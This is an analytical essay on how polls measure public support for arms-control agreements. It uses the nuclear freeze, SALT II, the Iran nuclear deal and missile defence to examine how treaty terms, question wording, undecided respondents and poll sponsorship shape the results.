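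The experiment presented arguments against the ban treaty but none for it. This reasonably approximates what happens when a government attacks a treaty that few people have heard of, but it probably exaggerates the effect the same arguments would have in a two-sided debate.

### The Prague study and simple frames

In *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf propose a theory of why such messages might work on arms control in general. They argue that the public knows little about arms control because it is complex and its practitioners discuss it in technical language. People therefore judge a treaty by simple frames, which let them form a consistent attitude without knowing the details. Politicians and experts can then change people's views by building on those frames. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New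 article on public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*, they tested this with a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and then with an experiment on elite cues in the United States and Britain.

The team's earlier findings suggest what the frames might be. In Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), which covers the same five countries, almost 90 percent of people approved of the idea of a new arms-control deal with China. The main attraction was a lower risk of nuclear conflict, along with better relations between Washington and Beijing. More than a third in every country said the strongest argument against a deal was that China would probably cheat, and more than a third said the same of Russia. In the United States, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 percent of people backed arms-control talks with China and Russia. Members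 of both parties agreed on this, although people knew little about specific agreements.

The same person can believe that a treaty makes war less likely and that the other side will cheat, since both ideas are easy to understand. A politician may be able to change that person's view of the treaty simply by reminding them of one of these beliefs. This would explain why the institutions message was so effective against the ban treaty, since weak enforcement raises the fear of cheating. The explanation is plausible, but people who know little about a treaty aren't necessarily easy to persuade. Someone can know nothing about its inspection rules and still have a fixed view on whether to trust Russia. Peace Research Center Prague's summary gives no effect sizes for the cue experiment, so the ban-treaty results remain the better guide to how far a message can shift support.

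### Graham's two worlds

Graham's collection of polls led him to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his "two-worlds" model, the general public forms its opinions separately from a policy elite that makes up less than 10 percent of the population. The elite's views change fairly quickly with media coverage, government policy and intellectual fashion. The general public responds to events in the news instead, and Graham found it fairly resistant to pressure from policy-makers.

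He also thought the public was more capable than most theories of public opinion assumed. People pay attention in short bursts, but they can make subtle distinctions on complex questions. For example, they opposed a one-sided halt to nuclear testing but favoured a mutual one. He believed leaders misjudge the public because they usually mistake the opinions of politically active people for those of the whole country.

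Graham used missile defence as an example of the public not following the experts. Expert opinion turned against building defences against nuclear missiles, but most Americans still wanted them in the Harris poll of December 1968. Graham thought popular presidents had more influence than experts, but could shift public opinion by at most 10 to 15 points.

The missile-defence case suggests that experts cannot easily educate the public, but it is less clear that people heard the experts and rejected their advice. The government was planning to deploy a missile-defence system, so anyone following the debate would have heard officials defend the idea as well as scientists attack it. Other people may have heard neither side.

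### Exposure and time

Everyone in an experiment reads the message, but a real debate reaches only part of the public. After eight months of argument over New START, at most 17 percent of Americans had heard a lot about it. If an attack as effective as the institutions message had reached only those people and gone unanswered, national support would have fallen by 19.1 × 0.17, or about 3 points, which two ordinary polls could not reliably detect. Critics could therefore have persuaded many of the people who were listening even though support held steady in CNN's polls.

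The same arithmetic can reconcile Graham's limit with the experiments. A message that shifts opinion by 19 points among those who hear it would have to reach between about half and four-fifths of the public to shift national opinion by 10 to 15 points. A popular president speaking on television might manage that, but a group of scientists probably couldn't. The calculation assumes that people at home react as strongly as survey respondents, which is generous because most of them won't be giving the president their full attention.

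Party cues also have to reach people to influence them. In 1999 only 7 percent of the Republican senators who voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty supported it, but Republican voters leaned towards ratification in Gallup's poll. Those voters may have disagreed with their senators, but many of them can't have known what their senators had done, since only about a quarter of the public knew the result of the vote.

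The two kinds of evidence also differ in timing. Guisinger and Saunders asked for people's opinions straight after the message, while Graham compared polls taken months or years apart. A large effect that disappeared within a fortnight would show up in an experiment but not in his data. The party split over nuclear testing in the 1956 election campaign was an intermediate case, lasting until about six months after the vote. Real campaigns can also have more effect than a single message in an experiment because they repeat their arguments for months. Opposition to SALT II kept growing in this way through the summer of 1979.

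Some of the disagreement arises because researchers are describing different kinds of opinion. Graham bases his case for stability largely on broad questions, such as whether to limit weapons by mutual agreement, and Herzog and colleagues also found broad attitudes hard to change. Opinion on a named treaty is less settled. Opposition to SALT II in the NBC/AP polls rose by 16 points between May and September 1979. That is more than Graham thinks a popular president can shift opinion, though events and people who had just started paying attention contributed to the rise.

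Graham and Smetana and colleagues still differ over how easily leaders can use what people already think. Graham believed that leaders could win the public over by using surveys to learn its views and then arguing in terms that fitted them. Smetana and colleagues likewise think that politicians and experts shape opinion by building on frames that people already use. But they regard opinion on arms control as elastic, while Graham's history mostly describes leaders, including Carter's officials, who misread the public or never tried to win it over.

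## Which treaty terms raise or lower support

Opponents of a treaty usually warn that the other side will cheat or come out ahead. Polls on the nuclear freeze show how much each of these fears can reduce support, because pollsters asked about the same proposal with different terms attached. Under a freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union would have stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, who ran a research institute in Massachusetts, proposed it in a 1980 memorandum. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), traced the movement from local votes in western Massachusetts in November 1980 to organised campaigns in all 50 states two years later.

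The freeze never became a treaty text, so polls on it measured support for the general idea. But their questions were more specific than most of that kind, because they often included details about who would be bound and whether compliance could be verified.

### Whether both sides are bound

In May 1983 Gallup asked 1,540 adults, in a survey for the National Association of Evangelicals, about a US-Soviet agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". According to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*, 60 percent of evangelicals and 75 percent of everyone else were in favour. Evangelicals made up 17 percent of the sample, so overall support was about 72 percent. Only 22 percent of the general public favoured a freeze by the United States alone.

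Removing the Soviet obligation from the freeze lowered support by about 50 points in 1983. Gallup's questions about nuclear testing in 1957 and 1958 had shown a similar gap, but events between those two polls might have explained it. In 1983 the same people answered both questions in the same interview, so intervening events could not explain the difference. No other term in the freeze polls had a larger effect.

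### Who is left ahead

In May 1982 a CBS News and *New York Times* poll found 72 percent in favour of a nuclear freeze, 21 percent against and 7 percent undecided. Support fell to 30 percent if the freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). That October, Gallup's president, Andrew Kohut, said on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) that 61 percent would not favour a freeze that let the Soviet Union keep an advantage.

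People disagreed about whether a freeze would have done so. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, the United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and its missiles were newer and could carry heavier loads. A freeze would have preserved both countries' advantages.

Congress argued about the same point. One Senate resolution, from Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, called for an immediate freeze. President Reagan endorsed a rival resolution from Henry Jackson and John Warner, which called for cuts to equal levels before a freeze. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose the second approach by 204 to 202. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that by then the two camps disagreed less about whether to freeze than about when. John Rousselot, a Republican congressman whom freeze campaigners were trying to unseat, told The MacNeil/Lehrer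 Report that he too would favour a freeze, given parity and proper monitoring. A poll question that mentioned only "a freeze" could have counted people from both camps as supporters.

Some Americans who feared falling behind the Soviet Union still supported a nuclear freeze. In Gallup's 1983 poll, more than half of evangelicals thought American nuclear inferiority posed a greater risk of war than a continued arms build-up, but 60 percent favoured the freeze. Some must have held both views, presumably because they assumed a freeze would leave the two countries level.

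### Whether anyone can catch cheating

Most Americans expected the Soviet Union to break its agreements, but most still wanted agreements with it. The table shows both attitudes. Most of the figures for distrust come from Graham, who collected poll questions about verification and cheating from 1945 to 1988.

| Poll | Did not trust the Soviet Union to keep an agreement | Wanted an agreement |
|---|---|---|
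| NBC/AP, March 1979 | 64 | About 70, to limit nuclear weapons |
| Gallup, 1982 | 60 | Close to 70, for a mutual, verifiable freeze |
| *Los Angeles Times*, January 1985 | 68 | Over 80, to reduce nuclear weapons |

In the first poll at least a third of respondents must have held both views, and in the third almost half. Distrust was also steady. The *Los Angeles Times* asked its question four times between March 1982 and November 1985, and each time 66 to 68 percent said the Soviet Union could not be trusted.

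Inspection is one way to reconcile the two attitudes, since people who can check on a rival don't need to trust it. In March 1946, 75 percent wanted international inspectors who could search any property in any country for signs of bomb-making. In April 1954, Gallup offered a choice of three policies on outlawing nuclear weapons. Sixty-nine percent wanted to keep negotiating but accept no plan without strict inspection, and 13 percent wanted to give up. Only about 10 percent would have given way on inspection to get an agreement.

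Other people were willing to sign without relying on Soviet good faith. In June 1955, 40 percent thought the United States should promise not to use nuclear weapons even though they did not think Russia would keep its word. When interviewers asked why, some said it was worth trying, and others said the United States could break the agreement if the Russians did.

It is harder to say how much checking would have satisfied the public. In January 1985, interviewers for the *Los Angeles Times* told people that some considered absolute verification impossible and thought that insisting on it would prevent any agreement. They then asked how certain respondents would need to be that the Russians were complying, and 58 percent still wanted complete certainty (Los Angeles Times 1985). Taken literally, this would rule out every treaty, but more than 80 percent in the same poll wanted one. Many respondents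 probably chose the strongest answer available to show that they wanted strict inspection, since their answer had no consequences for them.

Distrust could still produce opposition when a question presented cheating as certain. In October 1987, two months before Reagan signed the INF Treaty, 50 percent of respondents agreed that the United States should sign no agreements limiting nuclear arms because the Soviets would not keep their end of the bargain, while 45 percent disagreed. The agree-or-disagree format probably overstated opposition.

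A freeze would have been harder to check than SALT II. Lowenthal and Freedman explained that satellites and other remote sensors could detect newly deployed missiles and full test flights, but were much less useful for detecting component tests or production inside factories. SALT had mostly limited launchers, which are easy to count, whereas the freeze also covered production. On-site inspections could have helped, but the Soviet Union had often resisted them.

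In Gallup's 1983 poll, 72 percent favoured a verifiable freeze, but about three-quarters doubted that the Soviets would accept on-site inspection. At least nearly half of the public therefore favoured the freeze while doubting that Moscow would agree to the inspections it needed. Jim Bell, who analysed the poll for the evangelicals' association, thought people treated the question as hypothetical, believing that a freeze would be wonderful if the Soviets agreed to inspection but that nobody could realistically expect them to. If he was right, the 72 percent were endorsing the freeze as campaigners described it, and some of them might have rejected any version that negotiators could get.

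### What people made of the arguments

In April 1983, the Roper Organization asked how convincing people found six arguments for an immediate freeze and six against. Graham reports the results, and the table combines those who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument | Convincing (%) |
|---|---|
| **For a freeze** | |
| The US could spend more on social and economic programmes | 64 |
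| It would reduce tension and the threat of nuclear war | 58 |
| US foreign policy would become more moderate | 47 |
| It would establish a stable nuclear balance | 41 |
| Soviet foreign policy would become more moderate | 37 |
| It would encourage the Soviets to accept cuts later | 36 |
| **Against a freeze** | |
| The Soviets can't be trusted to keep to it | 66 |
| The US shouldn't sign while the Soviets expand abroad | 66 |
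| It would leave the Soviets ahead | 60 |
| The US couldn't replace its ageing weapons | 55 |
| Neither side would know if the other was complying | 53 |
| The Soviets would lose their incentive to negotiate cuts | 46 |

On average, 58 percent of respondents found an argument against the freeze convincing, and 47 percent found an argument for it convincing. A month later, Gallup still found about 72 percent in favour. People can evidently support a proposal even when they accept that it has serious faults, so an objection that convinces 66 percent of people won't necessarily win a campaigner 66 percent of the vote.

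Roper's respondents worried more about Soviet intentions than about inspection. Forty percent found the argument about trust very convincing, and 27 percent said the same of the argument that neither side could tell whether the other was complying. The two arguments describe much the same danger, but people may find a dishonest rival easier to picture than an inadequate inspection system.

### Cost, and countries outside the agreement

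Saving money was the most convincing argument for the freeze, and campaigners wrote it into some of their ballot measures. Michigan's measure urged Congress to move the savings to civilian use, and New Jersey's urged it to spend them on "human needs and tax reduction", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a paper by an opponent of the freeze.

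The savings would have been modest at first and grown over the following years. The Reagan administration had asked for $23.1 billion for long-range nuclear forces in the 1983 budget, and Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would affect at least $14.5 billion of it. That was 14 percent of the federal deficit the administration forecast, or 8 percent of the Congressional Budget Office's higher forecast. Roper's result shows that people liked the argument, but not how many points the promise of savings added to support. Measuring that would require asking some people about a freeze with savings and others about one without.

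Countries that stay outside an agreement probably reduce support for it, but the evidence is indirect. The security message that lowered support for the nuclear ban treaty makes sense only if some nuclear powers stay outside, though it also raised a more general fear about giving up weapons. The freeze polls didn't test the effect of outsiders, because they mentioned only the United States and the Soviet Union. Gallup's 1957 question assumed that every other country would stop testing too, so it can't show how many people would have accepted a ban that left out China or France.

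### The freeze on the ballot

In November 1982, voters in nine states, the District of Columbia and a number of cities and counties voted on whether to endorse a nuclear freeze. Nearly a third of the electorate could take part, according to Time's *Despite ballot-box appeal, the antinuke movement is worried*. Lowenthal and Freedman counted 28 measures, of which 25 passed. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* records that eight of the nine states voted in favour and that the measure won every county in New Jersey.

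California's Proposition 12 required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials, urging that the United States and the Soviet Union halt their nuclear weapons programmes "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides". In the campaign's advertisements, the actor Judd Hirsch told viewers "No trusting; no guesswork" and said there would be no deal without a way to check on the Russians. The advertisements presented distrust of Moscow as a reason for a verified freeze, which made it harder for opponents to use that distrust against the measure.

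California's Proposition 12 passed with about 52 percent of the vote, well below the roughly 70 percent who favoured a mutual, verifiable freeze in national polls. Part of the gap may reflect who votes and how California differed from the country. But ballot measures also commonly lose some of an early lead before the vote, since opponents need only raise doubts and unsure voters tend to vote no. Freeze supporters had an advantage that most initiative campaigns lack, as the Heritage Foundation complained that few organisations had opposed the measures locally and that the ballot reduced a complicated question to a choice for or against a halt. But Reagan attacked the movement, saying that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating it, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appeared in a 25-minute film that opponents planned to show in 40 states.

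In a Time poll after the vote, 39 percent agreed with Reagan's accusation that foreign Communists had "duped" the freeze movement's leaders. Even if all of them had opposed the freeze, a majority could still have supported it, and some of the 39 percent probably did.

The votes show less about how much the freeze mattered to voters. Two weeks before Kohut's broadcast, a *Newsweek* poll had found that 61 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a mutual, verifiable freeze. John Isaacs, who lobbied for the freeze and helped choose which congressmen to target, expected only 2 to 5 percent of voters to base their vote on the issue. He had good reason to give a high figure, so his low estimate is more believable than the poll result. The measures were also nonbinding, and a voter could support one as a general protest against the arms race without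 accepting any particular terms.

### How a conjoint experiment isolates one term

The freeze polls varied the terms haphazardly. Pollsters changed the wording from month to month and often asked the conditional question right after the general one, when respondents could see that the interviewer had added a drawback. The simplest remedy is a survey experiment in which half the respondents read about a freeze with on-site inspection and half read about one without it.

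That becomes impractical when a treaty has several terms. Suppose the Bergen Treaty, the invented missile agreement, can vary in five ways: whether it binds both sides, includes inspections, leaves the sides equal, brings in a third missile power, and saves money. With two options for each, there are 32 possible treaties. If 1,000 people each read one, about 31 read each version, and the margin of error for each is about 18 points.

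A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by having people compare many treaties and then pooling the answers. A computer draws each term at random, shows the respondent two treaties side by side, and asks which one they prefer. If 1,000 people each compare five pairs, they judge 10,000 treaty descriptions, about half of which include inspections. If people choose 58 percent of the treaties with inspections and 42 percent of those without, inspections add 16 percentage points to a treaty's chance of being chosen. Because the computer drew every term separately, the treaties with inspections were, on average, as equal and as costly as the others, so those terms can't explain the difference.

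This figure is an average, and it can hide a lot:

| Bergen Treaty | With inspections | Without inspections | Effect of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the two sides equal | 72% | 48% | +24 |
| Leaves the rival ahead | 44% | 36% | +8 |
| All treaties | 58% | 42% | +16 |

In this invented case, inspections raise support a great deal for an equal treaty but only a little for an unequal one. A negotiator who knew only the average effect would overestimate how much inspections would raise support for an unequal treaty. The average would also be lower if the researchers had included more unequal treaties.

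Asking survey respondents to choose between two treaties doesn't show whether they would accept either. Someone who dislikes all arms control still has to pick one, so researchers usually need a second question asking whether they would support each treaty on its own. Respondents also see every term in a table, whereas most people in a real debate would know only one or two.

Surveys without an experiment of this sort can show what worries people but not how much a different term would reassure them. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults in the autumn of 2023 that did not vary the terms of a treaty. Asked for the strongest reason against a deal, respondents most often chose cheating, at 39 percent for China and 29 percent for Russia. China's conduct towards Taiwan was chosen by 22 percent,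 as was Russia's conduct towards Ukraine and NATO. Another 13 percent for China and 19 percent for Russia thought that the US administration at the time could not negotiate good terms.

Better inspection rules could answer the first of these objections but would do little to persuade people who object to talking to Moscow at all. The worry about the administration doesn't concern any particular term either, and it might disappear under another president. Smetana and colleagues also found that only 15 percent could say what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Most people were therefore judging terms the survey had just explained to them, and after that explanation 94 percent called the treaty important for American security.

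### Details that reassure and details that alarm

The effect of a detail depends on what people assumed before they heard it. Most Americans who heard of a "nuclear freeze" in 1982 probably assumed it would bind both the United States and the Soviet Union, so adding the word "mutual" would have persuaded few of them. Removing the Soviet obligation, however, lost the support of most. A promise of inspection could have changed more minds than the word "mutual" because it was new information to people who expected the Soviets to cheat.

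Popular proposals also have more support to lose than to gain. In a CBS and *New York Times* poll of May 1982, interviewers asked the 79 percent who favoured a freeze or were unsure whether they would still favour one if either side could cheat undetected. They asked the 28 percent who opposed it or were unsure whether they would accept one if each side could catch the other cheating. This was fairer than most polls, which tested only the effect of bad news, but support could still rise by at most 28 percentage points and fall by as much as 72. A larger shift after the bad news would therefore not prove that people find alarming details more persuasive than reassuring ones.

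Another serious objection to such questions is that the pollster may be supplying a worry that respondents would never have raised. The campaigner Phyllis Schlafly showed how easy this is. Harris had found 74 percent in favour of an agreement to end all nuclear testing and 17 percent against. In *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II* she proposed asking instead about an agreement that stopped American tests but was more lenient towards the Soviet Union. The answers would have been very different, as she said, but her question described a different agreement.

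The objection has less force when people already share the worry. Distrust of Moscow was common long before the freeze, and the *1982 Chicago Council Survey* found that the public had grown more anxious about the military balance between 1974 and 1981. Opponents were also certain to raise these points. Reagan argued that a freeze would stop the United States from closing a "window of vulnerability", the danger that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in a first strike. A poll that left out cheating and Soviet advantage would not have measured opinion about the actual debate.

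The 30 percent support for a freeze that favoured the Soviets is a poor forecast of support after a debate. Respondents had to assume that the Soviets would have the advantage, whereas a real campaign would convince only some of the public of this. If a third of the public came to believe it and reacted as the poll suggests, support would fall by a third of the 42-point difference, from 72 to 58 percent. The fall could well be smaller, because some of those who believed the claim already opposed the freeze.

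Later polling fits the smaller estimate better. Kohut said in October 1982 that support for the freeze had hardly changed in the 15 months Gallup had tracked it. The following May, after Reagan had appealed for support at the evangelicals' annual meeting, about 72 percent still favoured a verifiable freeze. The word "verifiable" in Gallup's question probably helped, as did the lack of a negotiated text. A text would have obliged campaigners to say exactly who could inspect Soviet factories and how often.

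## When a change in the polls is not a change in opinion

The polls on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran show how easily differences between questions can look like swings in opinion, because several organisations asked about the deal in the same weeks. Under the agreement, announced on 14 July, Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the United States and five other countries would lift economic sanctions. The deal was not a treaty, so it did not need approval by two-thirds of the Senate, but Congress could try to block it and debated it until September.

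### One deal, four questions

Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015) compares two poll questions about the deal. Pew asked people how much they had heard about the agreement and then, without describing its terms, asked, "From what you know, do you approve or disapprove of this agreement?" ABC News and the *Washington Post* told people that the deal would lift sanctions in exchange for Iran "agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons", that international inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities, and that sanctions would return if Iran broke the agreement.

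CNN said only that the deal aimed to prevent Iranian nuclear weapons and that Congress had to approve it, then asked, "Do you think Congress should approve or reject the deal with Iran?" Quinnipiac University's question had the least detail: "Do you support or oppose the nuclear deal with Iran?" Most of the results in the table come from Pew's reports and a collection of polls by USIP, the United States Institute of Peace. Quinnipiac's August figures are for voters, and the others are for all adults.

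| Poll, 2015 | First reading | For | Against | Last reading | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 3 August | 28 | 57 | 20–25 August | 25 | 55 |
| Pew | 14–20 July | 33 | 45 | 3–7 September | 21 | 49 |
| CNN | 22–25 July | 44 | 52 | 4–8 September | 47 | 49 |
| ABC/*Post* | 16–19 July | 56 | 37 | 7–10 September | 51 | 41 |

Support for the Iran deal appears to fall 35 points between ABC's July poll and Pew's September poll, but to rise 18 points between Pew's July poll and ABC's September poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Do Americans support the Iran deal?* (2015) identifies wording as a likely major reason the July polls conflicted.

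Pollsters tested that explanation in three survey experiments that summer, each on two random halves of one sample.

| Test, 2015 | One half of the sample | For–against | Other half | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMediaEthics, August | Named the deal and offered "unsure" as an answer | 17–24 | ABC's full description, without offering "unsure" | 44–40 |
| CNN, August | Should Congress approve the deal? | 41–56 | Favour easing some sanctions in return for major restrictions and inspections? | 50–46 |
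| ABC/*Post*, September | Sanctions lifted for a promise not to make weapons | 45–44 | The same, plus inspectors and the return of sanctions | 51–41 |

The ABC test is the cleanest because its two versions differed by only one sentence. The Forward reported both results and noted that opposition declined as people received more information. But if each half had about 500 people, the difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the sentence on inspectors may have added little or nothing. When Pew explained the gap in July, it pointed to inspectors and returning sanctions. ABC's test suggests that these details accounted for the smaller part of the gap, since ABC found 45 percent in favour even without mentioning them, in the same week that Pew found 21.

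The blog post *What Do Americans Think of the Iran Deal?* (2015) suggests that people who knew little might hear "nuclear deal" and imagine that it gave Iran something nuclear. Some evidence supports this. In *Final Topline Results* (2015), a poll commissioned by the media-criticism site iMediaEthics, 11 percent thought the agreement authorised Iran to make a limited number of nuclear weapons. Only 25 percent picked its actual purpose, and most of the rest were unsure.

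CNN's two questions differed in more than the information they gave, because a person can like the idea of such a bargain and still want Congress to reject the one on offer. HuffPost's *Iran Deal Leaves The Public Confused And Skeptical* reports a YouGov poll in which 43 percent wanted their senators to oppose the deal, though about half of that group could have supported an agreement with different terms.

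White House spokesman Eric Schultz wrote that the more information pollsters gave people about the Iran deal, the more likely they were to support it, according to *Poll Results Widely Differ* (2015), a statement from the Iranian-American group PAAIA. The tests partly support his claim, but the pollsters had chosen which information to give. National Review's *Some Friendly Wording for the Iran Deal on the Washington Post's Poll Question* criticized ABC's description for leaving out the $55 billion to $150 billion in frozen assets that Iran would regain.

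In the University of Maryland's briefing survey of 702 registered voters that August, 68 percent were convinced by the argument that the deal would make an Iranian bomb more likely, and 56 percent were convinced by the rebuttal. At the end of the survey, 52 percent wanted their members of Congress to approve the deal and 47 percent did not. That 5-point lead is much narrower than the 19 points ABC found in July, and small enough to be due to chance.

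### Following one question

Comparing polls within each row of the first table removes the differences in wording. Support rose by 3 points in CNN's polls and fell by 3 in Quinnipiac's, 5 in ABC's and 12 in Pew's. Only Pew's change is clearly larger than sampling error. Its two polls had margins of error of 2.5 and 3.6 points, which gives a margin of about 4.4 points for the difference between them. Opposition changed by no more than 4 points in any row.

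Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015) reports that support for the agreement fell, but so did the share of people who had heard of it, from 79 to 69 percent. People don't usually forget that they have heard of something, so the September sample may have included more people who ignored the news, though some people may have forgotten.

This accounts for little of the drop, though. If each group had kept its July level of approval and only the sizes of the groups had changed, overall approval would have been about 30 percent, not 21. Approval fell even among those who had heard a lot, from 43 to 34 percent.

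Pew and ABC may both have been right. Pew's respondents had to answer from memory after a summer of criticism, while ABC's had just heard the terms. Support for the deal as people remembered it could have fallen without much change in support for the deal as a pollster described it. One of Pew's samples may also have been unusual. Either way, the four series are no evidence that large numbers of Americans turned against the deal that summer.

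Question wording also affected polls on missile defence, this time over a longer period. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system, soon nicknamed Star Wars, to shoot down nuclear missiles. Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, reviewed 46 national polls from 1981 to 1985 and found results ranging from 75 percent in favour to majorities against. People favoured missile defence when asked about defence in general and opposed it when the question emphasised cost or nuclear weapons.

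Support for building a missile defence system in space barely changed between July 1984 and March 1985, when Roper asked an identical question both times, with an argument for each side. It was 54 percent in the first poll and 52 percent in the second. Two other polls, taken eleven months apart with different wording, differed by 36 points. In April 1984 Penn and Schoen asked about weapons in space that would protect the country by destroying incoming missiles, and 75 percent were in favour. In March 1985 Harris asked about "spending billions of dollars" on a laser-beam and particle-beam system, and 39 percent were in favour.

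Roper did find a drop in support four months later, to 43 percent. Opposition stayed at about 35 percent, while the share who didn't know rose from 12 to 22 percent. On balance, people had moved from support to uncertainty rather than to opposition.

### The Panama Canal treaties and a rise that the polls did not show

President Carter signed two treaties in September 1977 under which Panama would take over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999. They needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, as arms-control treaties do, and were debated publicly for months. Senators changed the terms during the debate by adding an amendment that spelled out America's right to defend the canal.

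In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Panama Canal Treaty*, one supporter claimed that more and more people endorsed the treaties as the Senate and the public examined them. A popular version of this claim was that people dropped their objections once they learned that, under the amendment, the United States could still defend the canal.

In *Public Opinion and the Panama Canal Treaties of 1977* (1987), Ted J. Smith and J. Michael Hogan re-examined the polls and concluded that they did not show a rise in support for the treaties. Some pollsters had asked about the treaties alone. Others had asked whether people would favour them with an amendment keeping the United States' right to defend the canal, and support was far higher. Placing the second result after the first looks like a rise in support, but the people in the second group had learned of the amendment from the pollster, and most of the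 public had not.

Suppose 40 percent of people would support the invented Bergen Treaty without an inspection amendment and 65 percent with one. If the share of the public who know of the amendment grows from 10 to 20 percent, support should rise from 42.5 to 45 percent, a change too small for two ordinary polls to detect. To gain the full 25 points, the treaty's supporters would have to inform everyone.

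The method works for arms-control treaties, as for any other treaty, because it depends on comparing like questions. It also counters the argument in HuffPost's article *The Iran Deal* that Americans liked that agreement more as they heard more about it. Part of the article's evidence was the contrast between Pew's July result and ABC's, but the two pollsters obtained those results in the same week, so people had no time to learn anything in between.

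### Answers from people with no view

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of non-attitudes in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers each time when asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart differed about as much as answers two years apart, but they should have differed more if people had been gradually changing their minds.

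Converse inferred that a minority had firm views and that the rest answered as if at random. Christopher Achen later objected that vague questions could produce much of the instability in people's answers, even among those who did have views.

In Pew's July poll, 49 percent of those who had heard nothing about the Iran agreement still gave an opinion of it, with 36 percent disapproving and 13 percent approving. Most had presumably heard of Iran and judged the deal by their view of the country. Non-attitudes can therefore push a result in one direction, and a pollster cannot assume that they cancel out.

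To keep such answers out, a pollster may first ask whether people have heard enough to have an opinion, or may offer "don't know enough to say" as an answer. The effect of such a filter can be very large. In March 2015, before there was an agreement, ABC and the *Post* asked about a deal that would lift major sanctions and restrict Iran's nuclear programme "in a way that makes it harder for it to produce nuclear weapons". The Washington Times (2015) reported that 59 percent supported it and 31 percent opposed it. In July a survey for the Los Angeles *Jewish Journal* used almost the same description of the real agreement but offered "don't know enough to say". Among Americans as a whole, 28 percent were in favour and 24 percent against. Opinion may have changed in between, but the filter seems the likelier reason that the share taking no side rose by 38 points.

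The gap between two polls sometimes nearly disappears when undecided respondents are left out. In a mid-July poll that described the deal without mentioning inspectors, YouGov found 43 percent in favour, 30 percent against and 26 percent not sure. ABC found 56 percent in favour, 37 percent against and 7 percent with no opinion. Support looks 13 points higher in ABC's poll, but among people who took a side it was 59 percent in YouGov's and 60 percent in ABC's.

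Filters can also distort a trend, as they did in the NBC/AP polls on SALT II. When Pew asked about the Iran deal, disapproval among the whole public rose by only 4 points, and the share with no opinion rose by 8. Among people who had heard of the deal, approval fell by 11 points and disapproval rose by 9, which could suggest that supporters had switched sides. The safest course is to convert every figure into a share of everyone interviewed.

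Even a filtered answer may not matter much to the person who gives it. iMediaEthics asked people how upset they would be if Congress did the opposite of what they wanted. Opponents of the deal led overall when the question only named it. With ABC's description, supporters led by 44 percent to 40, but half of those supporters would not have been upset if Congress rejected it. Among people who would have been upset, opponents led with both wordings, by 21 percent to 12 when the question only named the deal and by 34 to 22 with the description.

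### Who paid for the poll

A campaign group that pays for a poll wants a result it can publish. It can choose favourable wording, or ask several questions and release the best result. Public Policy Polling ran a poll on the Iran deal on 23 and 24 July 2015 for Americans United for Change, a liberal advocacy group. One question asked whether Congress should let the agreement go forward "and closely monitor how the agreement is being implemented", or block it. Fifty-four percent chose to let it go forward and 39 percent chose to block it. CNN, which was interviewing on the same days, asked simply whether the deal should be approved or rejected, and found 44 percent for approval and 52 percent for rejection. The samples differed, since the sponsored poll covered registered voters, but tying approval to close monitoring must have made it more attractive.

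Sponsorship doesn't prove that a question is unfair. J Street, a liberal Jewish group, polled American Jews using ABC's wording, so its result of 60 percent in favour can at least be compared with ABC's 56 percent for the public. A respected name doesn't guarantee a fair question either. The Intercept's *Harvard Poll On Renegotiating Iran Nuclear Deal Used "Blatantly Biased Question"* (2017) reported that the pollster behind a Harvard-Harris question first said it was based on a hypothetical, then changed his account twice.

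While SALT II was still under negotiation, Phyllis Schlafly attacked a Harris poll in which 75 percent favoured the agreement. Harris had told people that it would limit the number of warheads and missiles. Schlafly objected that he had not told them it would leave the Soviet Union with larger missiles and more powerful warheads. She was right that he had described only the attractive half of the bargain, and Roper found much less support when it gave people more detail. But the questions she proposed mentioned only the drawbacks, and she offered no test of how much difference the missing facts made.

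Her complaint also applied to the level of support, not to changes in it. If Harris asked the same flattering question every few months, the wording would inflate support each time, and a real fall could still show. But when nearly everyone answers a question the same way, the results will hardly move, whatever happens to opinion on the actual programme. In February 1985, for example, a Finkelstein poll asked whether people wanted the United States to defend Americans against Soviet missiles, and 90 percent said yes.

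### Who is really answering

The Pew, ABC and CNN polls of 2015 were telephone surveys. Many newer polls, including much of the polling on AI, use online panels of volunteers who earn small rewards for answering. Some volunteers answer without reading the questions, and some lie about who they are to qualify for more surveys.

*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew, 2024) describes two online polls of volunteers. In one, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure is practically zero. In the other, run in December 2023, 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling of addresses, 3 percent agreed. Careless respondents often choose "yes" or "agree", so they inflate rare opinions most.

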